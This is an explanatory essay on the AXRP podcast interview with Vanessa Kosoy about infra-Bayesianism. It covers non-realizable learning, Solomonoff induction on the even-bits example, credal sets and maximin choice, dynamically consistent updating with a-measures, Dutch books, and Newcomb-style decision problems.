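# AXRP Episode 5: Vanessa Kosoy on Infra-Bayesianism

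## The interview and the problem it starts from

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of learning and decision-making for agents whose world is too complex to match any hypothesis they can hold. Vanessa Kosoy developed it with Alex Appel, who writes online as Diffractor, and they began publishing it as a sequence of posts on the forum LessWrong in August 2020. On 10 March 2021, the AI X-risk Research Podcast (AXRP) released an interview of a little over an hour in which its host, Daniel Filan, asked Kosoy about the posts. Kosoy was then a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people want.

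Appel and Kosoy (2020), in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, credit Kosoy with almost all of the ideas and theorems and Appel with writing the posts and filling in the proofs. They also warn that the posts keep building new concepts on earlier ones, as a mathematics textbook does, and that nobody can read them in one sitting. The interview contains very little mathematics. It gives the context that a reader of the posts needs, mainly what problem the theory addresses and why ordinary probability theory does not solve it.

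### Hypotheses, priors and the missing truth

The setting is reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by acting. An agent alternates between taking actions and receiving observations, and tries to bring about outcomes to which it gives high utility. A policy specifies what the agent does after every possible history of actions and observations. The agent does not know at the start how the world will respond, so it begins with a collection of hypotheses. Each hypothesis gives probabilities for the next observation after any history and action.

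A Bayesian agent also has a prior, the weights it gives its hypotheses before it sees any evidence. After each observation, it multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis assigned to what happened, then rescales the weights to sum to one. A hypothesis that starts with zero weight therefore stays at zero, and so does any hypothesis the agent never thought of.

Non-realizability means that none of the agent's hypotheses describes the true world exactly. Kosoy says in the interview that virtually all theoretical work on reinforcement learning assumes that one of them does. Appel and Kosoy point out that classical results cover the non-realizable case when a learner only has to predict or classify, but that few comparable results exist for agents that act.

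Kosoy argues that giving the agent more hypotheses would not fully solve this problem, because they would always leave out at least one part of the world, the agent itself. She gives two reasons. First, an agent that had an exact prediction of its own next action could look at the prediction and do the opposite. Second, an agent has to work out what each of its hypotheses predicts, so running the agent takes more computation than running any one hypothesis. A hypothesis that contained an exact copy of the agent would therefore take too much computation for the agent to use.

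The argument from computational limits is weaker than it looks, at least as a general claim about learning. Brittany Gelb repeats it in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025), a later introduction to the theory, and a commenter there asked when a learner needs to simulate the thing it is learning about. Suppose an unknown function labels each network with a number, which is either the size of the largest group of nodes that are all linked to each other or the size of the largest group with no links at all. No efficient learner can compute either number in general. But a learner that can choose its own questions can submit a network of n nodes in which every pair is linked. The answer is n in the first case and 1 in the second, so it tells the learner which function it is dealing with. Someone replied that the example was valid but mostly immaterial, because it is very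 implausible that anyone could write down a class of hypotheses that is feasible to learn and also contains an exact description of the universe. That seems right, though it rests on a judgement about which hypothesis classes are realistic, not on the paradox of self-reference.

Neither of Kosoy's reasons applies to a predictor that uses a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about how programs behave, including programs that consult the oracle. Suppose a program asks whether it is more likely to output 1 than 0, then does the opposite of what the answer predicts. A definite yes or no would be false, but if the oracle answers yes half the time and no half the time, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time and there is no contradiction. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) uses a predictor of this sort that belongs to its own class of hypotheses.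 However, no real computer can run such an oracle. Kosoy raises the idea in the interview and calls it "very fragile", because agents that use it to model one another must all agree on the same oracle in advance.

### What Bayesian learning guarantees, and when it stops

Bayesian learning comes with a strong guarantee if the true hypothesis is in the prior. Suppose the true hypothesis starts with weight w. The agent's overall forecast is a weighted average of its hypotheses, so it gives any history at least w times the probability that the true hypothesis gives it. The true hypothesis's total advantage over the agent is therefore at most a factor of 1/w, however many predictions they make, so its average advantage per prediction shrinks over time. Blackwell and Dubins's merging of opinions theorem makes this precise by showing that the agent's forecasts converge to the true probabilities.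 Gelb adds a qualification that the interview leaves out: the convergence holds for the policy the agent actually follows, but its beliefs about what would have happened under another policy can stay wrong.

If the prior leaves out the truth, there is no w and the argument does not apply. Sometimes this is harmless. Gelb gives the example of an agent that assumes a coin has some fixed unknown bias, with all biases equally likely. After h heads in n flips, the agent gives the next flip a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) of landing heads. If the coin in fact alternates strictly between heads and tails, the forecast settles at 1/2, which is as good as an agent with these hypotheses can do. But if the coin gives one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails, and so on, doubling each time, the forecast never settles. After the first seven flips the agent puts the probability of heads at 6/9,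 or two thirds, and the next eight flips are all tails. By the end of that run it expects tails, but then an even longer run of heads begins. The forecast swings forever between about one third and two thirds, and the agent is most confident just before it is wrong.

Some guarantees survive non-realizability if the environment is ergodic. Kosoy explains this loosely as everything converging to a stationary probability distribution, and gives the example of a Markov chain with finitely many states. (Strictly, the chain must also be able to get from any state to any other and must not cycle.) The doubling coin is not ergodic, since its share of heads never settles. Appel and Kosoy report that the best non-realizable result they could find for passive Bayesian inference, by Shalizi, depends on an assumption of this kind. Kosoy objects that the assumption is false of the world we care about.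 Physical systems settle down at thermodynamic equilibrium, but for the universe as a whole that equilibrium is heat death, which comes after everything interesting has happened.

### The even bits

Kosoy's main example in the interview is an infinite sequence of bits in which every even bit is zero and the odd bits follow no computable rule. For example, the odd bits might encode which computer programs eventually halt, which no program can work out in general. An agent can't learn to predict the odd bits, but it should be able to learn that the even ones are always zero. (Kosoy swaps odd and even partway through, but the argument is the same.)

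A Bayesian agent with only two hypotheses shows what can go wrong. Under hypothesis A, all even bits are zero and all odd bits are fair coin flips. Under hypothesis B, all odd bits are zero and all even bits are fair coin flips. The agent starts with equal weight on each and sees only zeros. Each odd bit doubles the weight of B relative to A, so before each even bit A has weight 1/3 and B has 2/3. The agent therefore gives the even bit a 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3 chance of being zero. When the bit comes out zero, the weights return to equal and the cycle repeats. After a million zeros, the agent still gives the next even bit a one in three chance of being a one. Hypothesis A predicts every even bit correctly, but the weight B gains on each odd bit cancels the weight A gains on each even bit.

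Kosoy instead wants a hypothesis that describes the even bits and makes no predictions about the odd ones. In infra-Bayesianism, such a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, in this case all those in which every even bit is certain to be zero. Filan asks why one wouldn't put ordinary probabilities over the members of the set and average them. Kosoy answers that the average is a single distribution, so it makes definite predictions about the odd bits too. The agent must also be able to compute that distribution.

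This is why Kosoy says Bayesian agents have a "dogmatic belief" that the world has low computational complexity. They can only use hypotheses that are easy to compute, so they assign probability one to the world being easy to compute. The world is actually hard to compute, and no evidence can correct a belief held with probability one. A Bayesian can still think that the odd bits are coin flips, which almost surely produce a sequence that no program could generate, but cannot doubt that some simple law, perhaps a random one, governs those bits.

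### Would Solomonoff induction learn them anyway?

Some listeners were not convinced. They had in mind Solomonoff induction, an idealised Bayesian method that mixes all computable hypotheses and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. It is meant to be universal, which *Solomonoff induction* (2026) explains as eventually converging to the correct predictions on every computable pattern. LessWrong users organised an online event around the episode, and on its page, *Infra-Bayesianism with Vanessa Kosoy*, one of them argued that the method would have no trouble. A program that writes zeros in the even places and copies the odd bits from a stored list is shorter than one that stores every bit, so the method should learn to predict the zeros.

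Another participant disagreed, because uncomputable odd bits make the whole sequence uncomputable, so the truth is not among the hypotheses. The first participant eventually conceded, for a more specific reason. Any stored list is finite, and a program has to do something when the list runs out. "Carry on with zeros in the even places" takes almost as many bits to write as "switch to ones from here on", so a preference for short programs does not seem to favour the pattern.

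That concession was a mistake, because *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) had already proved that if a computable rule correctly predicts certain bits of a sequence and abstains on the others, then Solomonoff induction's probability for the predicted bits converges to one, even if the other bits are arbitrary. The proof also shows what was wrong with the worry about lists. A program that breaks the pattern at a particular place amounts to a self-contained description of the sequence up to that place, and the combined weight of such descriptions tends to zero relative to that of all the programs that still fit the data.

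The theorem holds only if the raw weights for "next bit 0" and "next bit 1" are rescaled to add up to one. Without rescaling they add up to less, because some programs stop producing output. Lattimore and colleagues showed that the unscaled version can fail to converge even on a sequence in which every bit simply appears twice. Their proof also relied on an unpublished result that they knew from private communication. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, could not find a public version of that result and proved their own bounds. They showed that the squares of the errors on the patterned bits have a finite sum, so the errors go to zero. The sum of the errors themselves has no finite bound, which they showed using Kosoy's pattern of zeros in the even places. Along some sequences of length N, the total error grows at least about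 as fast as log N/(log log N)², which is extremely slow.

So the even bits do not distinguish infra-Bayesianism from Solomonoff induction. How much this matters depends on which kind of agent the example was aimed at. Kosoy never mentions Solomonoff induction in the interview, and she speaks of agents with bounded computation, whereas Solomonoff's predictor is not computable. The Bayesian with two hypotheses is a fairer picture of her target, and it does fail. The idealised method succeeds because its hypothesis class is so rich. Kusum shows this in the setting with reflective oracles. Changing the predictor's own forecasts only in the even places, so that they give zero with certainty, produces another hypothesis in the class. This hypothesis has some positive weight w, so the argument with the factor 1/w applies again. If p is the probability that the predictor gives to each even zero,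 the sum of log₂(1/p) over all the even places is at most K + C, where K is the length of the program that makes the change and C is a constant. This argument does not work for ordinary Solomonoff induction, because its forecasts are not computable and the altered forecaster falls outside its class.

Kusum also covers rules that only confine the next bit's probability to an interval, whereas the 2011 theorem dealt only with rules that determine the bit. All of these results concern passive prediction. They don't cover how an agent should act when it can predict only some of its actions' effects, which is the case Kosoy built the theory for.

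### Why Kosoy ties this to alignment

Kosoy's first reason in the interview is that researchers lack a clear account of what it means for a reinforcement learner to do well in a world it cannot describe. The second is that a proof of alignment within some mathematical model would eventually have to deal with non-realizability, since a theorem that assumes the truth is in the prior does not apply to a machine in the real world. The second reason will persuade only those who think such proofs are worth pursuing. Appel and Kosoy describe the aim more modestly, as good behaviour if the world has some easily computed properties that an agent can exploit.

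Some problems already on the alignment agenda also run into the same obstacle. One is embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the physical world. The classical picture reduces an agent to an input channel and an output channel and leaves out the physical world. Kosoy objects that human values, for example, may not be expressible in terms of a human's inputs and outputs. Another problem is reflection, since an agent that improves itself has to reason about itself without an exact model. Gelb links this to the question of whether an agent stays aligned as it changes or builds a successor. Kosoy adds decision problems in which something predicts the agent, such as Newcomb's problem, and treats them as a special case of non-realizability.

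All this is a good case that the standard assumption is wrong for the systems alignment researchers worry about, but it is not yet a reason to prefer infra-Bayesianism to any other theory that drops it.

### The episode as an introduction

Rohin Shah, who worked at DeepMind and wrote the weekly Alignment Newsletter, credited the episode with finally making the sequence of posts clear enough to summarise. Shah called the theory significant progress on embedded agency, but did not yet feel any wiser about its philosophy and questioned why an agent should plan for the worst case. Another listener, who had a humanities background, stopped at 28:19 to look up convex sets. Filan replied with a definition (a set is convex if it contains every weighted average of any two of its members) and said listeners could follow the interview without it.

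On the event's page, a participant wondered how an infra-Bayesian agent would ever learn from observation that something was predicting it. Filan replied that the participant had been unlucky enough to hear an interviewer who did not understand the learning theory and was "too afraid to ask". The interview does not explain this. Kosoy says that an agent will learn that the world lies inside one of its sets and will exploit this, but Filan does not ask how or how fast.

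Appel and Kosoy later added a note to the top of their own introduction advising newcomers not to start there, because the notation is obsolete and the posts were not written to teach, though they still contain some results that appear nowhere else. They recommend Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* instead. It devotes one of its five parts to ordinary reinforcement learning before introducing sets of probabilities, and covers decision problems with predictors in the last.

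## Sets of probabilities, worst-case choice and updating

### From one probability to a range

In Kosoy's simplest example of an imprecise hypothesis in the AXRP interview, the agent gives a single event a range of probabilities, say 0.3 to 0.45, and has no view about which values in the range are more likely. A bet that pays 1 if the event happens then has a worst-case expected value of 0.3. The opposite bet, which pays 1 if the event doesn't happen, has a worst-case expected value of 0.55, because the event's probability could be as high as 0.45. These values add up to only 0.85 because the two bets have different worst cases. Holding both bets guarantees a payment of 1, since each hedges the other.

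With more than two possible outcomes, the range becomes a credal set, which is a closed convex set of probability distributions. "Closed" means that the set includes its boundary, so there is always a worst member. "Convex" means that the set includes every weighted average of its members. Including these averages never changes the worst-case value, because the expected value under an average of two distributions lies between their expected values. In a classic example from Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion. The credal set for drawing red runs from 0 to 1. If the agent learns that at most 25 balls are red, the set shrinks to the range from 0 to 0.25, and the agent still has no opinion about where in that range the true probability lies.

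All of these ideas existed before 2020. The philosopher Isaac Levi based a theory of belief on sets of probabilities in *The Enterprise of Knowledge* (1980), and the statistician Peter Walley developed the statistics of imprecise probability in a 1991 book. In 1989, the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms under which an agent acts as if it had a set of distributions and judged each option by the distribution worst for that option. Kosoy says she had heard of the general idea but had not read much of this literature when she began.

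Infra-Bayesianism adopts Gilboa and Schmeidler's maximin rule, which selects the policy with the highest worst-case expected utility. Appel and Kosoy imagine an adversary, called Murphy, who sees the agent's policy and then picks the worst member of the set.

An agent with a credal set doesn't have to use the maximin rule, and Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2025) contrast it with two others. E-admissibility permits any option that is best under at least one distribution in the set. Maximality permits any option unless some single alternative beats it under every distribution. Suppose Kosoy's agent can buy the first bet for 0.4. E-admissibility and maximality both let it buy or decline, because buying is better if the probability is 0.45 and worse if it is 0.3. Maximin requires it to decline, because buying loses an expected 0.1 in the worst case. Bradley notes in a thesis on decisions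 under scientific uncertainty that Walley favoured a permissive rule.

### A prior over sets

An infra-Bayesian agent has many hypotheses, each of them a set, and a prior that gives them ordinary weights. To evaluate a policy, it finds the worst-case expected utility inside each hypothesis and then averages these values using the weights. If hypothesis Hᵢ has weight wᵢ, the value of policy π is

Σᵢ wᵢ · min { expected utility of π in e : e in Hᵢ }

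Suppose one hypothesis puts an event's probability between 0.3 and 0.45, another puts it between 0.6 and 0.8, and the agent gives them equal weight. A bet on the event is worth 0.3 under the first and 0.6 under the second, so it is worth 0.45 overall. Kosoy points out that one can also merge the hypotheses into a single set by averaging every possible pair of members, one from each. The merged set runs from 0.45 to 0.625, so the bet is again worth 0.45. Murphy can choose any member within each hypothesis but cannot change the weights.

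Some sets leave the agent nothing to learn. Appel compared two hypotheses about a coin whose flips the agent must predict. If Murphy picks the coin's bias once, at the start, the agent can estimate it from past flips and do well whatever the bias is. But if Murphy can pick a new bias before every flip, past flips are no guide to later ones and no strategy helps. Appel described the question of which hypotheses allow learning as a big unstudied problem.

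### Why the obvious update fails

A Bayesian agent updates its one distribution when it observes something. Appel and Kosoy give two reasons against the obvious extension to a set of distributions, which is to update each one separately and keep the results as the new set.

First, updating each distribution separately throws away evidence that favors some distributions over others. If one distribution gave the observation a probability of 0.5 and another gave it 0.01, both are still in the set on equal terms after the updates.

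The second problem is dynamic inconsistency, where the agent reaches a situation and no longer wants to do what it had planned to do there. Kosoy's example in the interview is counterfactual mugging, which involves a predictor, but the 2020 introduction shows the same problem with only a coin. The agent sees a fair coin flip and then says "heads" or "tails". It has Knightian uncertainty about which of two environments it is in. In COPY, it gets 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, if the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads"; if the coin lands tails, it gets 0.5 whatever it says. The agent has four deterministic policies.

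| Policy | Expected utility in COPY | Expected utility in REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Match the coin | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always say "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Say the opposite of the coin | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

The best plan is to say "tails" however the coin lands. The coin then lands heads, which had probability one half in both environments, so updating each one separately doesn't change the agent's uncertainty between them. Saying "heads" now earns 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" earns 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. Both choices have a worst case of 0, so the agent is indifferent between them, although it clearly preferred "tails" when it made its plan.

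A commenter on the introduction found a variant in which the agent abandons its plan. In this variant, saying "heads" when the coin lands heads yields 0.1 in REVERSE HEADS instead of nothing. Always saying "tails" still guarantees 0.5, and matching the coin now guarantees 0.3. But once the coin has landed heads, the worst case is 0.1 for saying "heads" and 0 for saying "tails", so the agent switches to "heads".

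The commenter thought the later self might be the one who is right. Kosoy replied that the same objection could be raised against Bayesianism, since nothing obliges people to base their present beliefs on an old subjective prior. She defended consistency using learning theory. Guarantees for a learning algorithm are stated from the standpoint of its prior, so an algorithm built to meet them should stay consistent with that standpoint. She allowed for exceptions when the earlier self has reason to trust the later self's reasoning more than its own. This is a good answer for someone designing an agent who wants a guarantee before switching it on, but it gives less reason for consistency to a person who has just seen the coin land heads.

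### Keeping track of the other branch

Appel and Kosoy solve this by giving each distribution two extra pieces of information. The first is a scale, so that a distribution that gave the observation a probability of 0.01 keeps only 0.01 of its mass. The scale alone makes the problem worse. If every outcome is worth 1, the two distributions in the earlier example have values of 0.5 and 0.01, so Murphy picks the second, which the evidence counts against. Its value is low only because nearly all of its mass was in branches that didn't happen.

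The second piece is a constant that records this missing value. A scaled distribution m together with a constant b is called an a-measure, written (m, b). In the coin example, the agent planned to say "tails" on tails. That branch contributes 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 in COPY and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, and the agent keeps these amounts as the constants when it sees heads. Saying "heads" then gives a total of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 in COPY and 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Saying "tails" gives 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 in COPY and 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS. The worst cases are 0.25 for "heads" and 0.5 for "tails", the same as in the original plan.

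In general, after observing an event, the agent replaces each a-measure as follows:

(m, b) → (m restricted to the event, b + value off the event)

The "value off the event" is the expected utility, under m, of the branches that the observation has ruled out. The agent then subtracts the same constant from every b so that earning nothing from here on has a worst-case value of 0, and divides everything so that earning 1 for certain has a worst-case value of 1. This rescaling doesn't change how policies rank. In the coin example, the agent subtracts 0.25 and divides by 0.5, which leaves "heads" with a worst case of 0 and "tails" with 0.5.

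The divisor plays the role of the probability of the evidence in Bayes' theorem. When the agent updates a prior over many hypotheses, it multiplies each hypothesis's weight by that hypothesis's divisor. For a hypothesis that contains a single distribution, the divisor is the probability of the event. Otherwise, it is the gap between the worst-case values of getting 1 and getting 0 from here on, which measures how much the agent still has at stake. If nothing the agent does can matter any more under a hypothesis, the divisor is 0 and the hypothesis drops out.

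An infradistribution is a closed convex set of a-measures, scaled so that a payoff of 0 has value 0 and a payoff of 1 has value 1. The full definition also adds every element that could never lower a worst-case value, so that sets that always give the same values count as the same object. These elements include the "sa-measures" that Filan asks about, which can have some negative mass as long as b is large enough to cover it. If every scale is 1 and every constant is 0 before these elements are added, the set is a credal set, and the infradistribution is called crisp.

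### The same thing as a way of taking expectations

Kosoy finds another description more elegant. A probability distribution gives each payoff function an expected value, so one can identify the distribution with the rule that turns payoff functions into numbers. For an ordinary distribution this rule is linear, so the value of two bets together is the sum of their separate values. It is also monotone, meaning that a payoff function that is higher everywhere never has a lower value.

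An infradistribution is a monotone rule that need only be concave and meet some technical conditions on continuity and scaling. Concavity means that a mixture of two payoffs is worth at least as much as the mixture of their values. For example, half of each bet from the beginning of this section pays 0.5 for certain, whereas the average of the bets' worst-case values is only 0.425. Legendre-Fenchel duality translates exactly between these rules and sets of a-measures.

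Unrealised branches can affect the agent's choice after an update. To value a payoff after seeing heads, the agent has to fill in some payoff for tails and apply its original rule to the whole. If the rule is linear, the tails payoff adds the same amount to every option, and rescaling removes it. If the rule is concave but not linear, the tails payoff can change which option ranks highest, because it can hedge one option and not another.

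Appel's first technical post listed the consistent update rule among the theory's main innovations. Kosoy later wrote that Gilboa and Schmeidler had already published an equivalent rule in 1993, in terms of preferences over actions, and that the theory's real novelty was combining imprecise probability with reinforcement learning. She also doubted whether the update rule was necessary, since good learning algorithms seemed more important in practice. In the interview, she says an agent with only credal sets can decide its whole policy in advance and follow it. Updating lets the agent work out its decisions as they come up instead.

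### What the update depends on

A Bayesian can work out what to believe without knowing what they want, but an infra-Bayesian needs a utility function to update in a dynamically consistent way, because the term b is an amount of utility. The value of b also depends on what the agent would have done in the branches that didn't happen.

Suppose the agent would have mistakenly said "heads" if the coin had landed tails. The tails branch is now worth 0 in COPY and still 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. When the coin lands heads, the worst case is 0.25 for saying "heads" and 0 for saying "tails". So the agent should now say "heads", even though it has seen the same coin and has the same uncertainty as before, and only what it would have done after tails has changed.

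In the interview, Filan asks whether a listener who converts to infra-Bayesianism in mid-life should start minimising over expected values from the day they were born, the day they first heard of the theory, or the day they converted. Kosoy hadn't considered the question before, but her intuition is that they should choose the policy that would have looked best from the beginning, treating their earlier behaviour as a constraint. The update rule does this automatically because it takes past and unrealised choices as given. For example, if someone's old habits would have made them say "heads" on tails, they should say "heads" on heads too after converting.

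Filan also asks whether someone who adopts infra-Bayesianism at 40 would do as well as anyone could after 40 years of "foolish ways". Kosoy expects the usual guarantees to hold from then on. But learning theory normally assumes that no mistake is irreversible, and adopting infra-Bayesianism can't undo an irreversible mistake already made. The agent also has the practical burden of estimating how well it would have done in situations it never met.

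### Does anything force the worst case?

Rohin Shah objected that nothing seems to require worst-case reasoning. Shah suspected that a best-case rule would give the same results if the rest of the theory were adjusted to match. Shah also did not think risk aversion was enough to justify worst-case reasoning, since human risk aversion looks quite different from assuming the worst.

Kosoy replied that the rule is meant to provide guarantees. If a class of hypotheses is learnable and the true environment satisfies one of them, then a sufficiently patient agent earns at least the worst-case value that this hypothesis allows. A best-case rule gives no such guarantee. If the true probability is in the range, an agent that values Kosoy's first bet at 0.45 and pays 0.4 for it may lose on average, but one that pays less than 0.3 can't. She also mentioned an unpublished theorem that virtually any guarantee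 one might want can be written in infra-Bayesian form.

Hurwicz rules fall between the two extremes. They give weight t to the worst case and 1 − t to the best, so with t = 0.5 the first bet is worth 0.375. Kosoy showed that maximin can reproduce a Hurwicz rule's choice if one first shrinks the credal set towards the distribution most favourable to the option that rule picks. But that distribution depends on the utility function, so the agent's hypothesis about the world would depend on its preferences. She also found that Hurwicz rules allow learning just as maximin does, at least for some natural classes of hypotheses, and left open whether any other interesting rule does. So learnability narrows the choice of rule but doesn't single out maximin. Shah was right that nothing forces the use of maximin, though anyone who wants a guaranteed minimum has a good reason to use it.

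Shah also worried about what fact in the world is supposed to determine the set. Suppose the even bits of a sequence are fair coin flips and another agent chooses the odd bits, perhaps with a slight preference for ones. A cautious person might make a small bet on a one, but with a crisp set and utility linear in money, the maximin rule bets either everything or nothing. Appel answered that the betting agent would have other hypotheses under which the odd bits are predictable, so it would bet occasionally and stop if it kept losing. Kosoy added that using a crisp set means assuming the true distribution is inside it, while a general infradistribution is more like a fuzzy property and gives a guaranteed minimum that varies with the true distribution. That explains the mathematics but not how an agent gets its sets.

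### Strokes and meteors

Several readers worried that the agent would plan only for disasters. One pointed out that he might have a stroke in the next few seconds but doesn't choose his policies with this in mind. Kosoy replied that the agent has a prior over many hypotheses, one of which can cap the probability of a stroke. The agent would learn this hypothesis and plan accordingly. It assumes the worst only about what is "not only unknown but unknowable".

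The rule uses the worst expected value, not the worst outcome. Appel noted that an agent trying to avoid the worst possible outcome would sacrifice everything else to do so.

In another example, the agent is choosing between slot machines while a meteor might come through the ceiling. Appel supposed that the agent gives 95% to the machines working as normal and 5% to a hypothesis under which anything could happen, including the meteor. Under the second hypothesis, every choice has the same worst case, death, so the hypothesis adds the same amount to each choice's value and doesn't affect which is best. The reader objected that some actions keep their value even if the meteor is coming, such as saying tearful goodbyes. Appel agreed that an agent with complete Knightian uncertainty about the meteor would spend a lot of time on goodbyes. With only 5% on the hypothesis, it would do so only if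 they reduced its normal reward very little. If a goodbye is worth 0.1 when the meteor is coming, it is worth saying as long as it reduces the agent's reward by less than 0.05 × 0.1 / 0.95, or about 0.005, when the meteor isn't coming.

A third reader thought the agent might destroy energy supplies to keep a hostile force from using them. The answer has the same form. The agent acts normally if the probability that things are normal, times what it would lose by destroying the supplies, exceeds the probability of the hostile hypothesis, times what it would gain by destroying them.

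These replies work, but they depend on the prior. An agent that put the meteor inside its main hypothesis, or gave too much weight to hostile hypotheses, would behave as the critics feared. Caution also gives up gains when the world turns out not to be hostile. For example, an agent that refuses to pay 0.4 for Kosoy's first bet loses an expected gain of 0.05 if the event's true probability is 0.45.

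### Dutch books

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent accepts one at a time although together they guarantee a loss. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) uses a variant in which the bets come one after another to argue that perfectly rational agents always have exact probabilities. Suppose someone offers an agent with Kosoy's interval the bet on the event for 0.4, and later the bet against it for 0.58. Their worst-case values are 0.3 and 0.55, so an agent that looks at each offer alone declines both. But buying both costs 0.98 and pays 1 for certain. An agent with a single probability p would never decline both, because the first bet is worth buying if p is above 0.4 and the second if p is below 0.42.

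However, infra-Bayesian agents evaluate whole policies. If an agent knows that both offers are coming, it sees that buying both guarantees a gain of 0.02, and consistent updating keeps it to that plan after the first purchase. The agent can still miss the gain if it has no idea that the second offer is coming.

Kosoy replied that it might depend on the specific argument, but that in one important setting infra-Bayesians are equivalent to certain Bayesians. Suppose the agent can randomise in a way that the environment can't predict. Its problem is then a zero-sum game against Murphy, and its maximin policy is a best response to Murphy's equilibrium strategy. A Bayesian who used that strategy as a prior would be happy with the same policy. In the coin example, the agent would say "tails" on tails and, on heads, say "tails" three times out of four. This earns 0.625 in both environments, more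 than any deterministic policy guarantees. A Bayesian who thinks the two environments equally likely also expects 0.625 from it and can't do better. But this Bayesian would be just as happy to match the coin, which guarantees only 0.25, so the maximin rule is stricter than the Bayesian one.

Gelb turns the Dutch-book argument against Bayesians. There are two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer, and a powerful predictor called Omega decides which one to ask. A player who bets on the answer gains $1.10 if right and loses $1 if wrong, and may also decline to bet. Bob, a Bayesian, assumes that his choice of answer has no effect on the truth or on which question Omega asks. Whatever single distribution he adopts, one answer to the question in front of him has a probability of at least one half, so he expects to gain at least 5 cents and bets. But Omega knows the true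 answers and how Bob would reply to each question, and picks one that he will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob wins only if he would have been right on both, which happens a quarter of the time, so he loses 47.5 cents per round on average. (Gelb calls this a sure loss, but it is close to certain only over many rounds.)

Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, uses the set of all distributions that Bob might have adopted. For any fixed pair of answers, the set includes a distribution under which Omega asks the question she gets wrong. She would therefore lose by betting in the worst case, so she declines. Bob could also avoid losing by supposing that his answer affects the question or the truth, which Gelb describes as an odd causal structure to believe in. Ingrid's refusal depends on Omega being able to foresee her answers. If she could pick them with a coin that Omega couldn't predict, she would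 be right half the time whichever question came up, and betting would be the better choice.

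## Decisions when something predicts the agent

In Newcomb's problem, a predictor called Omega offers the agent two closed boxes, and the agent can take either the first box alone or both. The second box always holds $1,000. Omega put $1,000,000 in the first box if it predicted that the agent would take only that one, and left it empty otherwise. Omega can simulate the agent and is never wrong, so an agent that takes only the first box gets $1,000,000 and one that takes both gets $1,000.

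Counterfactual mugging is another game with Omega, who flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $1,000,000, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 on heads. Before the flip, an agent who would pay expects to gain ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $100 = $499,950, and an agent who would refuse expects to gain nothing. But once the coin has landed heads, an agent who pays loses $100 and gets nothing in return.

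### What the decision theories advise

Causal decision theory ranks actions by what they would cause. The agent's choice can't change what is already in the boxes. If the first box is full with probability p, taking it alone is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. Evidential decision theory ranks actions by the expected value of the outcome given that the agent takes them. Taking one box is excellent evidence that the box is full, so this theory recommends one box. Updateless decision theory (UDT) recommends following the best policy, as judged before any evidence came in.

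| Problem | Causal | Evidential | Updateless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Take both | Take one | Take one |
| Counterfactual mugging, after heads | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |
| XOR blackmail | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |

Kosoy mentions XOR blackmail in the AXRP interview as a case that evidential decision theory gets wrong. An honest blackmailer who can predict the victim sends a letter demanding money only if exactly one of two things is true: the victim's house has termites, or the victim will pay. Once the victim receives the letter, paying is evidence that there are no termites, so evidential decision theory recommends it. But paying doesn't affect whether the house has termites, and a policy of paying leads the blackmailer to send the letter when there are none.

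Kosoy thinks something is wrong with causal theory because one-boxers end up richer. Causal theorists have a good reply, which is that a friend who could see into both boxes would tell the agent to take both, whatever was in them. One-boxers end up richer because Omega offers them a full box, and every one of them could have had another $1,000 by taking the second box too. Their wealth doesn't vindicate evidential theory either. If the boxes are transparent, an agent who sees that the first box is full learns nothing more about its contents by choosing. Evidential theory therefore also recommends taking both, and its followers end up poor too.

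The dispute is partly about how to set up the problem. As the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains, a decision table works only if the states in its columns are independent of the agent's acts. The contents of the first box are causally independent of the agent's choice but strongly correlated with it, and the two sides disagree about whether the causal independence or the correlation matters.

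A causal theorist can also agree that they would benefit from becoming a one-boxer before Omega makes its prediction. Kosoy notes that classical agents would commit in advance to paying in counterfactual mugging if they could, but they need an external device to bind them to that commitment. So the disagreement is about whether to judge a single act or a whole policy. Infra-Bayesianism ranks policies, and its update rule keeps the agent's later choices consistent with that ranking. Choosing this standard doesn't refute the causal theorist, and the standard is still contentious. *On Functional Decision Theory*, by a philosopher who refereed a paper by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on a close relative of UDT, explains why their account has had trouble gaining acceptance in academic philosophy and argues that it is wrong.

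### Why a predictor makes the world non-realizable

Kosoy treats predictors as a special case of non-realizability because the paradox of self-reference applies to them too. If an agent could foresee what Omega, the predictor, will predict, it could do the opposite. So an agent that Omega can predict has no exact description of Omega among its hypotheses.

The usual form of a hypothesis is also too narrow. Its only inputs are actions and observations, so it can't represent the box being full because of the agent's policy.

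Newcomb's problem alone doesn't show that a new theory is needed, though. The agent sees what is in the first box only after choosing, so everything it will ever see fits an ordinary hypothesis that taking one box pays $1,000,000 and taking both pays $1,000. A Bayesian who came to believe this hypothesis would take one box.

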